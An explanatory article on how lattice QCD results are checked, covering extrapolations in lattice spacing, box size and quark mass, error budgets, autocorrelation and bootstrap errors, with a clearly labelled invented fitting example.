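# Error budgets, blinding and FLAG averages: quality control in lattice QCD and its use for automated AI research

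## What lattice QCD computes and where its errors come from

Lattice quantum chromodynamics (lattice QCD) is a numerical method for calculating the properties of hadrons, which are particles made of quarks, such as the proton and the pion. QCD is the theory of the strong force, which gluons carry between quarks. At high energies the force is fairly weak, and theorists can compute its effects by hand as a series of shrinking corrections. At the energies that matter inside a proton, the force is so strong that the corrections stop shrinking and this approach fails. In 1974 the physicist Kenneth Wilson proposed putting the theory on a grid of points in space and time, which puts its equations in a form a computer can evaluate.

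Physicists use lattice QCD to calculate quark masses, the strength of the strong force and various quantities they need to interpret particle decays. Experiments cannot directly check many of these results, so the field has developed its own ways of deciding when to trust them. AI systems doing research can face the same problem, so these methods are of some interest outside physics.

### The grid and the sampling

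*Lattice Quantum Chromodynamics* (Davies, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025), a review chapter for the Particle Data Group, describes the standard set-up, a grid with three dimensions for space and one for time. Quark fields are defined on the points and gluon fields on the links between neighbouring points, with each link holding a three-by-three matrix of complex numbers. The lattice spacing, *a*, is the distance between neighbouring points. *Future Requirements of Lattice Field Theory Calculations on European High-Performance Computing Facilities* (Aarts, Bali and colleagues, 2026) gives its usual range as 0.04 to 0.1 femtometres (fm; one fm is 10⁻¹⁵ metres, a little more than the radius of a proton). The paper describes typical grids as having between ten million and a billion points and spanning several fm in each direction.

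A lattice action is a particular way of writing QCD on such a grid. It assigns a number to every possible arrangement of the gluon fields, and that number determines the arrangement's weight. Any physical quantity is then a weighted average over all arrangements. The simulation treats time mathematically as a fourth direction of space, so the weights behave like ordinary probabilities.

Nobody can compute this average exactly. A grid with 64 points along each side in space and 128 in time has about 34 million points, with four links per point and eight independent numbers per link, or more than a billion variables in all. Lattice physicists therefore sample. Their algorithm starts from one arrangement, changes all the links slightly according to artificial equations of motion, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that makes each arrangement appear in proportion to its weight. One sampled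 arrangement is a configuration. A set of configurations with the same spacing, box size and quark masses is an ensemble, and Davies and colleagues say the usual aim is about a thousand independent configurations. Aarts and colleagues compare a configuration to a snapshot, which has no direct physical meaning until one averages over many.

Simulating the quarks takes most of the computing time. At every step the computer solves a system of linear equations with ten billion unknowns or more, which takes more computation the lighter the quarks are. The up and down quarks are very light, and for many years groups simulated heavier ones because they lacked the computing power to use the physical masses. Generating ensembles takes so much computing time that collaborations share them through an archive, the International Lattice Data Grid, and several groups may compute different quantities, or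 the same one, from the same configurations.

### Reading a mass from a correlation

To find a particle's mass, one picks a combination of quark fields that can create the particle at one time and another that can remove it a time t later. The average of their product over the ensemble is a correlation function, and it has the form

C(t) = A₀e^(−E₀t) + A₁e^(−E₁t) + …

where E₀ is the energy of the lightest state with the right properties and the later terms belong to heavier states. The heavier states die away faster. After a while only the first term matters, and for a particle at rest E₀ is its mass, so the mass is the rate at which the correlation decays. On a grid with a spacing of 0.09 fm, a pion correlation falls by about 6% with each step in time and a proton correlation by about 35%. The coefficient A₀ is useful too: for the pion it yields the decay constant, which governs how fast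 the pion decays into lighter particles.

The analyst has to choose which range of t to fit. If the range starts too early, heavier states contaminate the answer, and if it runs too late, noise swamps the signal. According to Davies and colleagues, the signal-to-noise ratio for a proton or neutron falls exponentially with t, at a rate equal to the particle's mass minus one and a half pion masses. That is a loss of about a factor of 40 for each extra fm of time, and recovering it through statistics alone would take about 1,600 times as many configurations. The usable window is therefore short, and reasonable analysts can disagree about where it begins and ends.

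### What goes in and what comes out

The computer works only with pure numbers. It returns the mass of the proton multiplied by the lattice spacing, and it has no idea how long the spacing is. QCD itself leaves a few numbers open, and *The Hadron Spectrum from Lattice QCD* (2007) counts them: one mass for each quark flavour (up, down, strange and so on), plus one overall scale. Experiment has to supply these. (There is one more possible parameter, an angle connected with the difference between matter and antimatter, which nearly everyone sets to zero.)

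Fixing the scale means choosing one quantity that experiment has measured well and requiring the simulation to reproduce it. With a hadron H, the spacing is

a = (a·m_H from the lattice) / (m_H from experiment).

The quark masses are set in the same way, by adjusting them until the ratios of certain hadron masses to the mass of the hadron that sets the scale match their measured values. Davies and colleagues list the common choices of hadron.

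| What has to be fixed | Measured number that usually fixes it |
|---|---|
| Lattice spacing | mass of the Ω or Ξ baryon, the pion decay constant, or energy differences between bottom–antibottom states |
| Up and down quark mass (usually one common value) | pion mass |
| Strange quark mass | kaon mass |
| Charm quark mass | mass of the η_c or D_s meson |
| Bottom quark mass | mass of an Υ, B or B_s meson |

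A lattice QCD calculation takes a few measured quantities as inputs and computes everything else. A plot in *Ab-initio Determination of Light Hadron Masses* (2009) compares computed light hadron masses with their measured values. The pion, kaon and Ξ have no error bars because their masses were inputs, and the rest are predictions. *2+1 flavor light hadron spectrum with PACS10 configurations* (2026) uses the same three masses as inputs, at 0.1350, 0.4976 and 1.3148 GeV, and computes the pion and kaon decay constants and the masses of the proton and related baryons.

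Since there are more measured hadrons than free parameters, one can repeat the calculation with a different input and check whether the answer stays the same, as it should. *Kenneth Wilson and lattice QCD* (2015) recounts a case where it did not. Early simulations gave clearly different strange quark masses depending on whether the input was the kaon or the φ meson, because of an approximation that nearly all groups made at the time.

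That approximation concerned sea quarks, the pairs of quarks and antiquarks that continually appear and vanish between and around a hadron's permanent quarks. Simulating them requires so much computation that until the 1990s most large simulations left them out, which physicists call quenching. N_f is the number of flavours of sea quark in a simulation. N_f = 2+1 means up and down quarks of equal mass plus a heavier strange quark, N_f = 2+1+1 adds charm, and N_f = 0 is the quenched case.

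### Statistical and systematic error

Statistical error comes from having a finite number of configurations. It shrinks as one over the square root of their number, so four times as many configurations halve it. This holds only if the configurations are independent, but each one is generated from the previous one, and on fine grids some features of the gluon field change very slowly from one to the next. Davies and colleagues warn that groups who miss this can underestimate their statistical error.

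Systematic error comes from the method, so more configurations do not reduce it. Quenching is the clearest case. *Lattice QCD meets experiment in hadron physics* compared a range of well-understood quantities with their measured values. Quenched results were off by 10 to 20%, while simulations with up, down and strange sea quarks agreed with experiment for all of them.

Lattice papers usually print the statistical and systematic errors separately, in that order. *Ab-initio Determination of Light Hadron Masses* gives the mass of the Ξ* baryon as 1.561(15)(15) GeV, so each error is 0.015 GeV. That result used the Ω mass to set the scale, and using the Ξ mass instead gave 1.565(26)(15) GeV. The measured mass is 1.533 GeV, a little over one combined error below both results.

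In *FLAG Review 2024*, the latest report of the Flavour Lattice Averaging Group (FLAG), which reviews published lattice results, Aoki, Blum and colleagues (2024) call the error from quenching "uncontrolled". Here the word means that a group that leaves out the sea quarks has no parameter it can vary to see how much the omission matters. Three other sources of error do have such a parameter. The grid has a nonzero spacing, the box has a finite size, so that a particle can interact with itself across the boundary, and the simulated up and down quarks may be heavier than the real ones. A correct answer requires the limits of zero spacing, infinite volume and real quark masses. Groups approach these limits by simulating at several values of each parameter and extrapolating, though they can also simulate directly at the real masses. They can then estimate the error that remains after each limit.

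Some quantities have further systematic errors. Quark masses, for instance, depend on a convention, and converting from the lattice convention to the one other physicists use adds uncertainty. Once other errors fall below about 1%, electromagnetism and the small difference between the up and down quark masses also begin to matter, but many simulations still leave both out.

### Universality

The obvious way of putting quarks on a grid produces sixteen particles where there should be one, and the known fixes all have drawbacks. Wilson's action makes the fifteen extra particles very heavy, but it breaks chiral symmetry, which QCD has when quarks are massless. Staggered quarks take little computing time to simulate, but they keep some of the extra particles, and the procedure for removing their effects rests on arguments that took a long time to settle. Domain-wall quarks preserve chiral symmetry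 almost perfectly by adding a fictitious fifth dimension, which takes a lot of computing time.

These actions give different answers at any nonzero lattice spacing because, for slow, long-wavelength processes, each lattice theory behaves like ordinary QCD plus extra terms whose size depends on the action. These terms shrink with a power of the spacing, so all the actions must give the same result as the spacing goes to zero. This property is called universality.

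Groups that use different actions have different errors at nonzero lattice spacing, but universality implies that their results should agree in the limit of zero spacing. If one group has extrapolated badly, the results will probably disagree, so comparing them is a useful check. Aarts and colleagues call this cross-validation scientifically necessary and liken it to the separate experiments at CERN that measure the same quantity with different detectors. Aoki and colleagues report that calculations which meet their quality criteria agree in almost all cases, "confirming universality within the accuracy reached".

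Several groups have computed how B mesons decay into lighter mesons, and Davies and colleagues note that the results do not always agree within their stated errors, which suggests that some groups have underestimated their systematic errors. Even when results do agree, the agreement cannot reveal a mistake that the groups share, such as an effect they have all neglected. Groups that use the same ensemble also share its statistical fluctuations. And a group that knows what others have found may unintentionally stop looking for errors once its own result matches theirs.

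### In what sense the field is simulation-only

Once its inputs are set, lattice QCD has no parameters left to adjust, so its results can be tested against experiment. The calculated masses of the proton and closely related particles agree with the measured values, with all errors under control. But physicists mostly use these calculations for quantities that no experiment can isolate.

The decay of a kaon into a pion, a lepton (an electron or muon) and a neutrino is a good example. In this decay a strange quark turns into an up quark. How readily that happens depends on a constant of nature, |V_us|, one of the entries in a table of quark-mixing parameters known as the CKM matrix. But the quarks sit inside a kaon and a pion, and the strong force changes the rate by a factor f₊(0), the form factor, which would be exactly 1 if the strange quark were as light as the up and down quarks. Experiments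 see only the whole decay, so they measure the product:

|V_us| · f₊(0) = 0.21654(41).

Measurements of the decay K → πℓν, however precise, determine only the product |V_us|f₊(0). Lattice QCD supplies f₊(0). Aoki and colleagues give f₊(0) = 0.9698(17) for simulations with N_f = 2+1+1, and dividing the measured product by this value gives |V_us| = 0.2233(6). The lattice and experimental uncertainties contribute about equally to the error.

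The lattice form factor is used to test whether the known quarks are the only ones. If they are, the squares of the three entries in the first row of the CKM matrix must add up to one. The largest entry, from nuclear decays, is 0.97373(31), and the third is too small to matter. The sum is 0.9980(7), which is below one by about three times its error. The gap may be a sign of unknown physics or of a mistake. If the true form factor were 2% lower, the gap would close and the kaon data would look the same. But 2% is eleven times the lattice error that Aoki and colleagues quote, so the lattice result can explain the gap only if that error is badly underestimated.

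Tau lepton decays give another value of |V_us|, 0.2184(21), but it does little to settle the disagreement because its error is more than three times as large, it depends on its own theoretical assumptions, and it lies even further from what the sum requires. Lattice QCD's success with the proton mass is only partial evidence that the form factor is right, because the form factor needs a different and more complicated correlation function with its own sources of error.

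A reader who wants to use 0.9698(17) has to trust the uncertainty, 0.0017, as much as the central value, and the field has several steps to justify that trust. The group that does the calculation draws up an error budget, a table that lists each source of uncertainty and its size. Increasingly, groups also blind the analysis, hiding the true value from their own members until they have fixed their procedure. Other groups compute the same quantity with other actions, and the results are compared. FLAG then rates each calculation against published criteria and averages those that pass.

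## Extrapolating in lattice spacing, volume and quark mass

A published number such as f₊(0) = 0.9698(17) depends on extrapolations in the lattice spacing (the continuum extrapolation), the size of the box and the quark masses (the chiral extrapolation). Physicists have a theory of how the error shrinks in each case, but these theories mostly leave some coefficients open, so a group fits them to its own data. The group also has to decide which terms to include in the fit and which data points are good enough to use, and much of the systematic error in a lattice result comes from these decisions.

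### The lattice spacing

The continuum extrapolation starts from the extra terms that separate a lattice theory from ordinary QCD at long wavelengths. The physicist Kurt Symanzik proposed a way to order them by powers of the spacing:

L_eff = L_QCD + aL₁ + a²L₂ + …

L stands for the Lagrangian, the expression that specifies a theory's particles and their interactions. L₁ and L₂ contain every interaction of the right dimension that the symmetries of the lattice action allow, each with an unknown coefficient. A quantity Q computed on the lattice therefore varies with the spacing as

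Q(a) = Q(0) + c₁a + c₂a² + c₃a³ + …

and the aim of the extrapolation is Q(0).

The symmetries of the action determine which terms appear in the discretization error. Wilson's original action has an error linear in a, so halving the spacing halves the error. Most groups that use it add a term and tune its coefficient to cancel the linear error, giving an "O(a)-improved" action. Staggered and domain-wall quarks have enough chiral symmetry to exclude the linear error. With O(a)-improved Wilson, staggered or domain-wall quarks, the leading error is proportional to a², so halving the spacing divides it by four.

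A rough estimate of the a² error is (aΛ)², where Λ is the typical momentum in the process. Davies and colleagues put Λ at about 300 MeV for many quantities, which makes the error about 3% at a = 0.12 fm and 0.8% at 0.06 fm. The error is larger for heavy quarks because the quark's mass takes the place of Λ. For a charm quark, at about 1.5 GeV, the same estimate gives 20% at 0.06 fm. For a bottom quark, at about 4.5 GeV, it exceeds 100% at that spacing, and the expansion breaks down. Groups that simulate charm directly therefore use actions improved further to suppress these errors.

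This scheme rests on a conjecture. *Symanzik effective actions in the large N limit* (2013) notes that it had been proved to all orders only for two simpler theories, φ⁴ theory and quantum electrodynamics (QED), and only for versions without a lattice. Lattice groups still rely on it, and the main practical evidence for it is that calculations with different actions usually agree when extrapolated this way.

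### Logarithmic corrections

The coefficient of a² is not quite constant. The strength of each extra interaction changes slowly with the distance scale, as the strong force itself does. Husung (2022), in *Logarithmic corrections to O(a) and O(a^2) effects in lattice QCD*, worked out the resulting form of the error, which is a sum of terms like

a² [g²(1/a)]^Γ

where g²(1/a) is the strength of the strong force at the scale of one lattice spacing. It shrinks roughly as 1/log(1/aΛ), so the correction amounts to a power of a logarithm. If Γ is positive, the error vanishes faster than a², and if Γ is negative, it vanishes more slowly.

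If Γ is strongly negative, fitting a straight line in a² can give the wrong continuum limit. In the two-dimensional O(3) sigma model, a toy model, the smallest Γ is −3, and errors that should fall as a² look almost linear in a over a long range of spacings. For QCD with up to four flavours of sea quark, Husung finds no exponent much below −0.3 in any of the cases considered, which include improved Wilson and domain-wall quarks. The correction from Γ = −0.3 is mild. With Λ at 300 MeV and the simplest formula for g², going from 0.12 to 0.06 fm would reduce such an error by a factor of 3.6, compared with 4 for a pure a² error.

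The number of terms causes more trouble. For improved Wilson quarks, Husung lists thirteen extra interactions at order a² that do not involve the quark masses and eleven more that do. *Determination of α_s(m_Z) by the non-perturbative decoupling method* (2022) counts eighteen when all the quarks have the same mass. Each has its own unknown coefficient, and many of the exponents are close together, so terms can add up or cancel over the range of spacings that a group can simulate. No group has enough spacings to fit them all. Husung recommends including the leading exponent in the fit and varying it over the predicted range to see how much the result changes.

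*The determination of potential scales in 2+1 flavor QCD* (2024) also tested different logarithmic factors, in continuum fits for r₀ and r₁. These are lengths defined from the force between two very heavy quarks, and groups use them to convert lattice units into fm. The paper's main fits assume pure a² errors, although the predicted exponents for its action include −0.11, 0.25 and 0.52. Changing the logarithmic factors changed the continuum values, but leaving out the coarsest spacing, or the two coarsest, changed them by as much or more.

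### Staggered quarks and their extra pions

Staggered quarks have an additional error that depends on the lattice spacing. The action describes four copies of each quark, called tastes to distinguish them from real flavours such as up and down. In the continuum limit the four tastes are identical and do not mix. On the lattice, interactions that change one taste into another break the symmetry between them, as Husung (2025) explains in *Logarithmic corrections to O(a^2) effects in lattice QCD with unrooted Staggered quarks*.

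The effect is most visible in the pion. The quark and antiquark each come in four tastes, so each combination of flavours gives sixteen pions instead of the one in the real world. A remnant of chiral symmetry keeps one of the sixteen light. The other fifteen are heavier, and the differences in Mπ² shrink roughly as a². A simulation that sets the lightest pion to 135 MeV therefore still contains heavier ones, and quantities that depend on pions are affected by some average over all sixteen.

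Bazavov, Clarke and colleagues (2025) ran into this at several spacings in *Hadronic vacuum polarization for the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*, which computes part of the contribution of quarks and gluons to the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. On their 0.15 fm ensemble, two of the heaviest pions together outweigh the ρ meson, which in reality decays into two pions, and one of the group's correction methods does not work there. At 0.09 fm they also computed correlations with lighter valence quarks, chosen so that a suitable average over all sixteen pion masses equals the physical mass. This lowers the lightest pion's mass to about 84 MeV.

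Staggered simulations also have to remove the surplus copies from the sea, which they do by taking the fourth root of the factor by which the quarks change each configuration's weight. The exponents in Husung's 2025 paper are for the version without the root, where the smallest is −0.273 with no sea quarks and −0.301 with four flavours. Davies and colleagues report that theoretical arguments and numerical evidence support the root as long as the group takes the spacing to zero before lowering the quark masses towards their small physical values.

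### An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose a group has computed a quantity Q at three lattice spacings, with an error of 0.002 on each value. The values follow Q = 1.200 + 3a² + 60a⁴ exactly, with a in fm, so the correct continuum result is 1.200.

| a (fm) | Q (± 0.002) | Contribution of the a² term | Contribution of the a⁴ term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.2556 | 0.0432 | 0.0124 |
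| 0.09 | 1.2282 | 0.0243 | 0.0039 |
| 0.06 | 1.2116 | 0.0108 | 0.0008 |

The group does not know the formula. It knows only that the leading error should go as a², and there are three natural fits.

| Fit | Points used | Q at a = 0 | Chi-squared | Distance from 1.200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in a² | all three | 1.1962 ± 0.0025 | 0.5 for one degree of freedom | 1.5 errors too low |
| Straight line in a² | 0.09 and 0.06 fm | 1.1983 ± 0.0039 | none (two points, two parameters) | 0.4 errors too low |
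| Quadratic in a² | all three | 1.2001 ± 0.0061 | none (three points, three parameters) | almost none |

Chi-squared measures how far the data lie from the fitted curve, in units of their errors, and a value of about 1 per degree of freedom is normal. The line fitted to all three points has a chi-squared of 0.5, so it fits well, and its result has the smallest error. But that result is also the furthest from the true value, because the line compensates for the missing a⁴ term with too steep a slope, 4.1 where the true coefficient of a² is 3. The line still passes within 0.6 error bars of every point, and the steeper slope mainly affects the result at a = 0, where there are no data.

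The usual check is to drop the coarsest point and see whether the extrapolated result moves. Here it moves up by 0.0021, which is in the right direction but less than the error on either fit. Because the two fits share data, the shift should be compared with the error on their difference, about 0.0030. The shift is 0.7 of that error, and 0.7 squared is 0.5, which equals the chi-squared of the straight-line fit to all three points. With only three points, the two checks contain the same information. The quadratic fit does not help either, because its a⁴ coefficient is 61 ± 87, which is consistent with zero.

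The group therefore cannot determine from the data whether the a⁴ term is present, and if it reports 1.1962 ± 0.0025, it is assuming the term is absent. The quadratic fit allows for the term, and its error is 2.4 times larger. Symanzik's theory gives no reason for the a⁴ term to be absent, so the quadratic fit should be taken seriously.

Smaller errors would expose the problem. With errors of 0.0007, which take about eight times as many configurations, the straight line would have a chi-squared of 4, and chance produces a value that large less than 5% of the time. Adding a finer spacing would also help. The formula gives 1.2050 at a = 0.04 fm, and a straight-line fit to the results at 0.09, 0.06 and 0.04 fm then gives 1.1990 ± 0.0022, within half its error of the true value. But for the same box, a grid with a spacing of 0.04 fm has five times as many points as one at 0.06 fm and 81 times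 as many as one at 0.12 fm.

### What groups do with more spacings

Published calculations of high precision use more than three spacings. Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026), in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment*, used seven, from 0.132 down to 0.048 fm, for the same kind of muon calculation as Bazavov and colleagues. BMW is the Budapest-Marseille-Wuppertal collaboration. Their fit form is

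A₀ + A₂a²α_s^γ + A₄a⁴ + A₆a⁶

where α_s is the strength of the strong force at the scale of the lattice spacing (g² divided by 4π). They try six values of γ between 0 and 2.5 to cover the logarithmic corrections, and for each one they either keep all the terms, drop a⁶, or drop both a⁶ and a⁴. That makes eighteen fit forms. They also repeat the fits without some of the coarsest spacings, but always keep at least one more spacing than there are parameters. The group then weights the fits by their quality and counts the spread among them as an error, a step that belongs to the error budget.

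The rule about parameters is sensible because it ensures that the data can rule out any fit. But if the group in the invented example followed it, they would have to discard the two-point line and the quadratic, leaving only the line through all three points, which is the worst of the three fits. The rule is safe only when there are enough lattice spacings to test the curved fits too.

Another common approach is to include higher powers of a in the fit but restrict their coefficients to a plausible range. Bazavov and colleagues restrict the coefficients of their highest-order terms to 0 ± 2, in units where a coefficient of about 1 is natural. The fit can then include some curvature without the error growing as much as in an unrestricted fit. The result depends somewhat on the range, so a group should vary it. Bazavov and colleagues also restricted the coefficient of a term that corrects for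 slightly wrong quark masses, and widening that range by a factor of ten left their results essentially unchanged.

A group can also compute the same quantity in two ways that have different errors at nonzero spacing but must agree at a = 0. Djukanovic, von Hippel and colleagues (2024), in *The hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 at long distances*, use improved Wilson quarks, which require improving the operator for the electric current as well as the action. Two independent sets of coefficients for improving the current give results that approach the continuum at different rates, and in earlier work the group counted any difference at a = 0 as a systematic error. One set turned out to have used a preliminary number, and when its source published the final value, the coefficients changed significantly and moved much closer to the other set. The group now bases its main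 result on the other set and uses the corrected set as a cross-check.

### A fit that needed a logarithm

In a muon calculation by Bazavov and colleagues, the choice of fit form changed the continuum result. They split the calculation into window quantities, parts of the full result that groups define identically so that they can compare them. The short-time window, up to about 0.4 fm, spans only a few lattice spacings, so it has the largest discretisation errors.

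The group computed it at five lattice spacings from about 0.15 to 0.04 fm, with two lattice versions of the electric current. The "local" version puts the quark and antiquark fields on the same grid point, and the "one-link" version puts them on neighbouring points. For the one-link current, short-distance theory implies an error that scales as a² log(a), in addition to the usual powers of a.

Without the logarithm, the one-link fit had a poor chi-squared per degree of freedom, and its continuum result was in tension with the one from the local current. Including the logarithm gave a good fit and removed the tension. The local-current fits were better without a logarithm, so the group could not make one choice for both currents.

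A rough calculation shows why the powers of a could not make up for the missing term. Between the coarsest and finest spacings, a² falls by a factor of about 13, while a² log(aΛ) falls only by about 5, taking Λ as 0.6 GeV, the value that the group used. A fit with only a² therefore removes too little of the error at the finest spacings. The group allowed for this kind of uncertainty by averaging over fits with and without the logarithm, with different powers of α_s, different highest powers of a and different sets of spacings. Its result for the largest part of this window is

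48.139(11)(91) × 10⁻¹⁰

where the second error is systematic. It is eight times the statistical error, and it includes the spread among the extrapolations, so more configurations at the same spacings would hardly improve the result.

The poor chi-squared was already a warning, but the second current made the diagnosis much clearer. In the invented example, the wrong fit has a good chi-squared, and a second version of the same quantity, with a different a⁴ term, might have been the only sign of the error. Comparing the two currents cannot reveal a problem with the action, because both use the same one.

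### The size of the box

In most lattice simulations the opposite faces of the box are joined, so a particle that leaves on one side comes back on the other. A proton or kaon constantly emits and reabsorbs pions, and some of these pions travel around the box before they are reabsorbed, which shifts the particle's mass and other properties. Pions dominate the effect because they are the lightest hadrons and so travel furthest. The chance of a pion crossing a box of length L falls exponentially with L, so the shift is roughly proportional to exp(−MπL), where Mπ is the pion mass.

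In units where Mπ × L is a pure number, a length of 1 fm corresponds to 1/197 MeV. With the real pion mass of 135 MeV, the numbers are:

| MπL | exp(−MπL) | Box length at 135 MeV | Grid points per side at a = 0.06 fm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0% | 4.4 fm | 73 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 5.8 fm | 97 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 7.3 fm | 122 |

The shift in a quantity is this factor times a coefficient, which is usually well below one for simple quantities. Davies and colleagues say that the shifts are below 1% once MπL reaches about 4, and that most large simulations meet this condition. The estimate applies to single-hadron quantities in boxes larger than about 2 fm. Smaller boxes squeeze the hadron itself, and the formula no longer applies.

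The coefficient also depends on the pion mass. Chiral perturbation theory, the theory of pions at low energy, gives a shift proportional to Mπ² exp(−MπL) at one loop, its first approximation, because lighter pions interact more weakly. A pion at 135 MeV with MπL = 3.2 therefore gives about the same shift as one at 200 MeV with MπL = 4. FLAG accounts for this factor when it rates the volumes a group has used.

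Groups can test the formula by simulating the same spacing and quark masses in boxes of two sizes. Djukanovic and colleagues have such a pair at a spacing of 0.085 fm and a pion mass of about 280 MeV, with boxes of 2.7 and 4.1 fm (MπL of 3.9 and 5.8). They use the smaller box to check that their theory describes the shift and leave it out of the final analysis. A group with only one volume has to rely on the theoretical estimate, and Davies and colleagues say that groups often inflate its error to allow for the higher orders that the calculation leaves out.

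Finite-volume effects can still be the largest source of error in a precise result. In BMW's 2017 muon calculation, the uncertainty from correcting for a 6 fm box was the largest. MπL was about 4.1, which is fine for many purposes, but this quantity depends heavily on pairs of pions at long distances. For its 2020 calculation, the collaboration ran dedicated simulations in a box of about 11 fm, which reduces exp(−MπL) by a factor of about 30. These simulations used a single, fairly coarse spacing of 0.112 fm and a different action chosen to make the taste effects small.

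The choice of theory can also matter. Bazavov and colleagues corrected their intermediate window, which covers times from 0.4 to 1.0 fm, using several models of how pions behave in a box. One simple model gave noticeably different corrections from the more complete ones, and they kept it in the average. Their result for the largest part of this window was 206.90(14)(61) × 10⁻¹⁰, and the disagreement among the corrections was one of the largest sources of systematic error.

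Some quantities, such as those for processes with two hadrons in the final state, have larger volume effects that fall only as powers of 1/L. When a kaon decays into two pions, for example, the pions can meet anywhere in the box, and the energy shift includes terms like 1/L³. Physicists can use the way the energy depends on the volume to calculate how strongly the two particles scatter.

Electromagnetism has the same problem for a different reason, which is that the photon has no mass. Forces carried by massive particles fall off exponentially over a distance set by the mass, which is why the pion mass appears in exp(−MπL). The photon sets no such distance, so the effect of a charge on its own images in neighbouring copies of the box falls only as a power of L. Doubling L to take MπL from 4 to 8 divides the exponential factor by 55 but only halves an error proportional to 1/L.

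A more basic difficulty is that a single charged proton cannot exist in a box with joined faces. Gauss's law relates the charge in a region to the electric field flowing out of its surface, and this box has no surface, so its total charge must be zero. The most common fix, called QED_L, removes the part of the photon field that is constant across space, which amounts to adding a uniform background charge. It leaves errors proportional to 1/L, 1/L² and so on, and physicists can subtract the first few. At MπL = 4 the first three powers of 1/(MπL) are 25%, 6% and 1.6%, so subtracting the first two terms helps a great deal. These percentages apply to a correction that is usually about 1% or less of the total. Other groups compute the photon's part analytically in infinite volume, or use boundary conditions that allow a net charge.

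### The quark masses

Lattice physicists usually describe the mass of the up and down quarks through the mass of the pion, because Mπ² is nearly proportional to the quark mass. A pion of 420 MeV therefore means up and down quarks almost ten times too heavy. Heavier up and down quarks save computing time partly because the box can be smaller. At 420 MeV, a box of side L = 2 fm has MπL above 4, but at the physical pion mass of 135 MeV, reaching 4 requires a box of nearly 6 fm.

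Chiral perturbation theory describes how to get from heavy pions to real ones. It treats pions as the basic particles and expands in powers of their mass and momentum. For a typical quantity,

Q(Mπ) = Q₀ [1 + c₁ξ + c₂ξ log ξ + …], with ξ = Mπ²/(4πf)²

where f is the pion decay constant, about 92 MeV in this convention, so that 4πf is about 1.16 GeV. In many cases the theory fixes c₂, the coefficient of the logarithm, in terms of quantities that physicists already know, while c₁ comes from the fit. The terms left out are of order ξ².

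The expansion works well only if ξ is small. It is 1.4% at the real pion mass, 7% at 300 MeV and 14% at 430 MeV. The coefficients of the higher terms can be several times larger than one, so at 400 MeV and above, the terms that a fit leaves out may be several percent of the result, and including them adds unknown coefficients. The expansion works less well for kaons, for which the same ratio is about 18%. Bazavov and colleagues use the proportionality between Mπ² and the quark mass only close to the real pion mass, because extending it to kaons can introduce significant deviations.

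The logarithm is the main reason chiral extrapolations can go wrong. It changes the slope more as the pion gets lighter, so a curve that looks straight between 300 and 430 MeV can bend below 300 MeV, where the group has no data. A simple polynomial would fit the same points and miss the bend. Davies and colleagues describe how groups used to fit both kinds of function and take the difference as the systematic error, which was often substantial. If both fits agree with the data but disagree at 135 MeV, the data cannot determine which is right.

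Simulations at or near the real quark masses have removed most of this problem. Once a group has data at the physical point, or on both sides of it, the fit only interpolates, and functions that match the data differ little there. The BMW ensembles are scattered closely around the physical masses of the light and strange quarks, so Stokes and colleagues need only terms linear in the distance from the physical point.

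The quark masses still have to be accurate. In an earlier calculation by the Bazavov group, the pion on the 0.09 fm ensemble was about 6% too light, and correcting for this was a significant source of systematic error. For the 2025 calculation, the group used a new ensemble at the same spacing with a pion within 2% of its physical mass, and needed no significant correction.

Djukanovic and colleagues combine the two approaches. They use pion masses from 131 to 430 MeV, including three ensembles at the physical mass, with spacings of 0.085, 0.064 and 0.049 fm. The heavier ensembles help determine how the result varies with mass and have smaller statistical errors. But at the finest spacing, 0.039 fm, the lightest pion mass is 337 MeV. The fit therefore relies on the mass dependence at the coarser spacings also holding at 0.039 fm, with some allowance for how discretisation errors change with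 mass. An error in the mass part of the fit can then shift the continuum limit, which is one reason groups usually fit the spacing and the masses together.

Groups still have to extrapolate in mass for the bottom quark. Simulations at the full bottom mass are barely within reach even with spacings of about 0.03 fm, on grids of 144 points a side in space and 288 in time. One method is to simulate quarks between the charm and bottom masses and extrapolate upwards, using a theory that expands in the inverse of the heavy quark's mass. Another is to compute ratios of a suitably scaled quantity at neighbouring masses, each a fixed factor heavier than the last. The theory fixes these ratios at exactly 1 for an infinitely heavy quark, so the group can interpolate to the bottom mass between this value and its data at lighter masses.

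## Combining the errors into one total

After finishing its extrapolations, a group usually has several defensible answers, each of which depends on input numbers with their own errors. The group lists these uncertainties in its error budget and then combines the entries into one total.

### The statistical error

The textbook error on an average is the standard deviation of the measurements divided by the square root of their number. For lattice data this is often too small, because neighbouring configurations resemble each other, an effect called autocorrelation. If a quantity's value on one configuration has a correlation of 0.6 with its value on the next, 0.36 with the one after that, and so on, the variance of the average is (1 + 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 4 times the textbook value. A thousand configurations then give the same precision as 250 independent ones, and the true error is twice the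 textbook error.

In general the factor is 2τ, where τ, the integrated autocorrelation time, is one half plus the sum of the correlations at every separation. In this example τ is 2. Groups can estimate τ directly, but the correlations at large separations are noisy, so they also use binning. They average consecutive configurations in blocks and treat each block as one measurement. Here, bins of 10 configurations give an error 1.8 times the textbook value, and bins of 50 give 1.96 times. But a thousand configurations make only 20 bins of 50, and an error estimated from 20 bins is uncertain by about 16%. Groups usually increase the bin size until the error stops growing, which requires a long enough simulation.

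Bazavov and colleagues used both checks in their muon calculation. They found no sign of autocorrelation in the light-quark data, for which they had used at most every other stored configuration. The strange and charm data had significant autocorrelation, and they used bins of up to ten configurations. This left 158 independent measurements at a lattice spacing of 0.06 fm.

A published result is rarely a simple average, since it comes out of a chain of fits, so the group can estimate its statistical error with the bootstrap. The group draws N bins at random from its N bins, allowing repeats, and runs the whole analysis on the draw. It repeats this many times and takes the spread of the answers as the statistical error. Quantities computed on the same ensemble fluctuate together, and the bootstrap preserves this correlation because every step of the analysis uses the same draw. Drawing single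 configurations instead of bins would ignore the autocorrelation and make the error too small.

### Errors from the inputs

The error on the lattice spacing affects every result that involves a length or a mass. The muon's anomalous magnetic moment is a pure number, but calculating it still requires the spacing, because the calculation uses the muon's mass and windows whose edges are defined in fm. Bazavov and colleagues set the scale with the Ω baryon, whose experimental mass has an error of 0.02%. Their lattice measurements of that mass have larger errors, 0.13% on the 0.09 fm ensemble and 0.7% on the 0.04 fm ensemble, so most of the scale error comes from the simulation.

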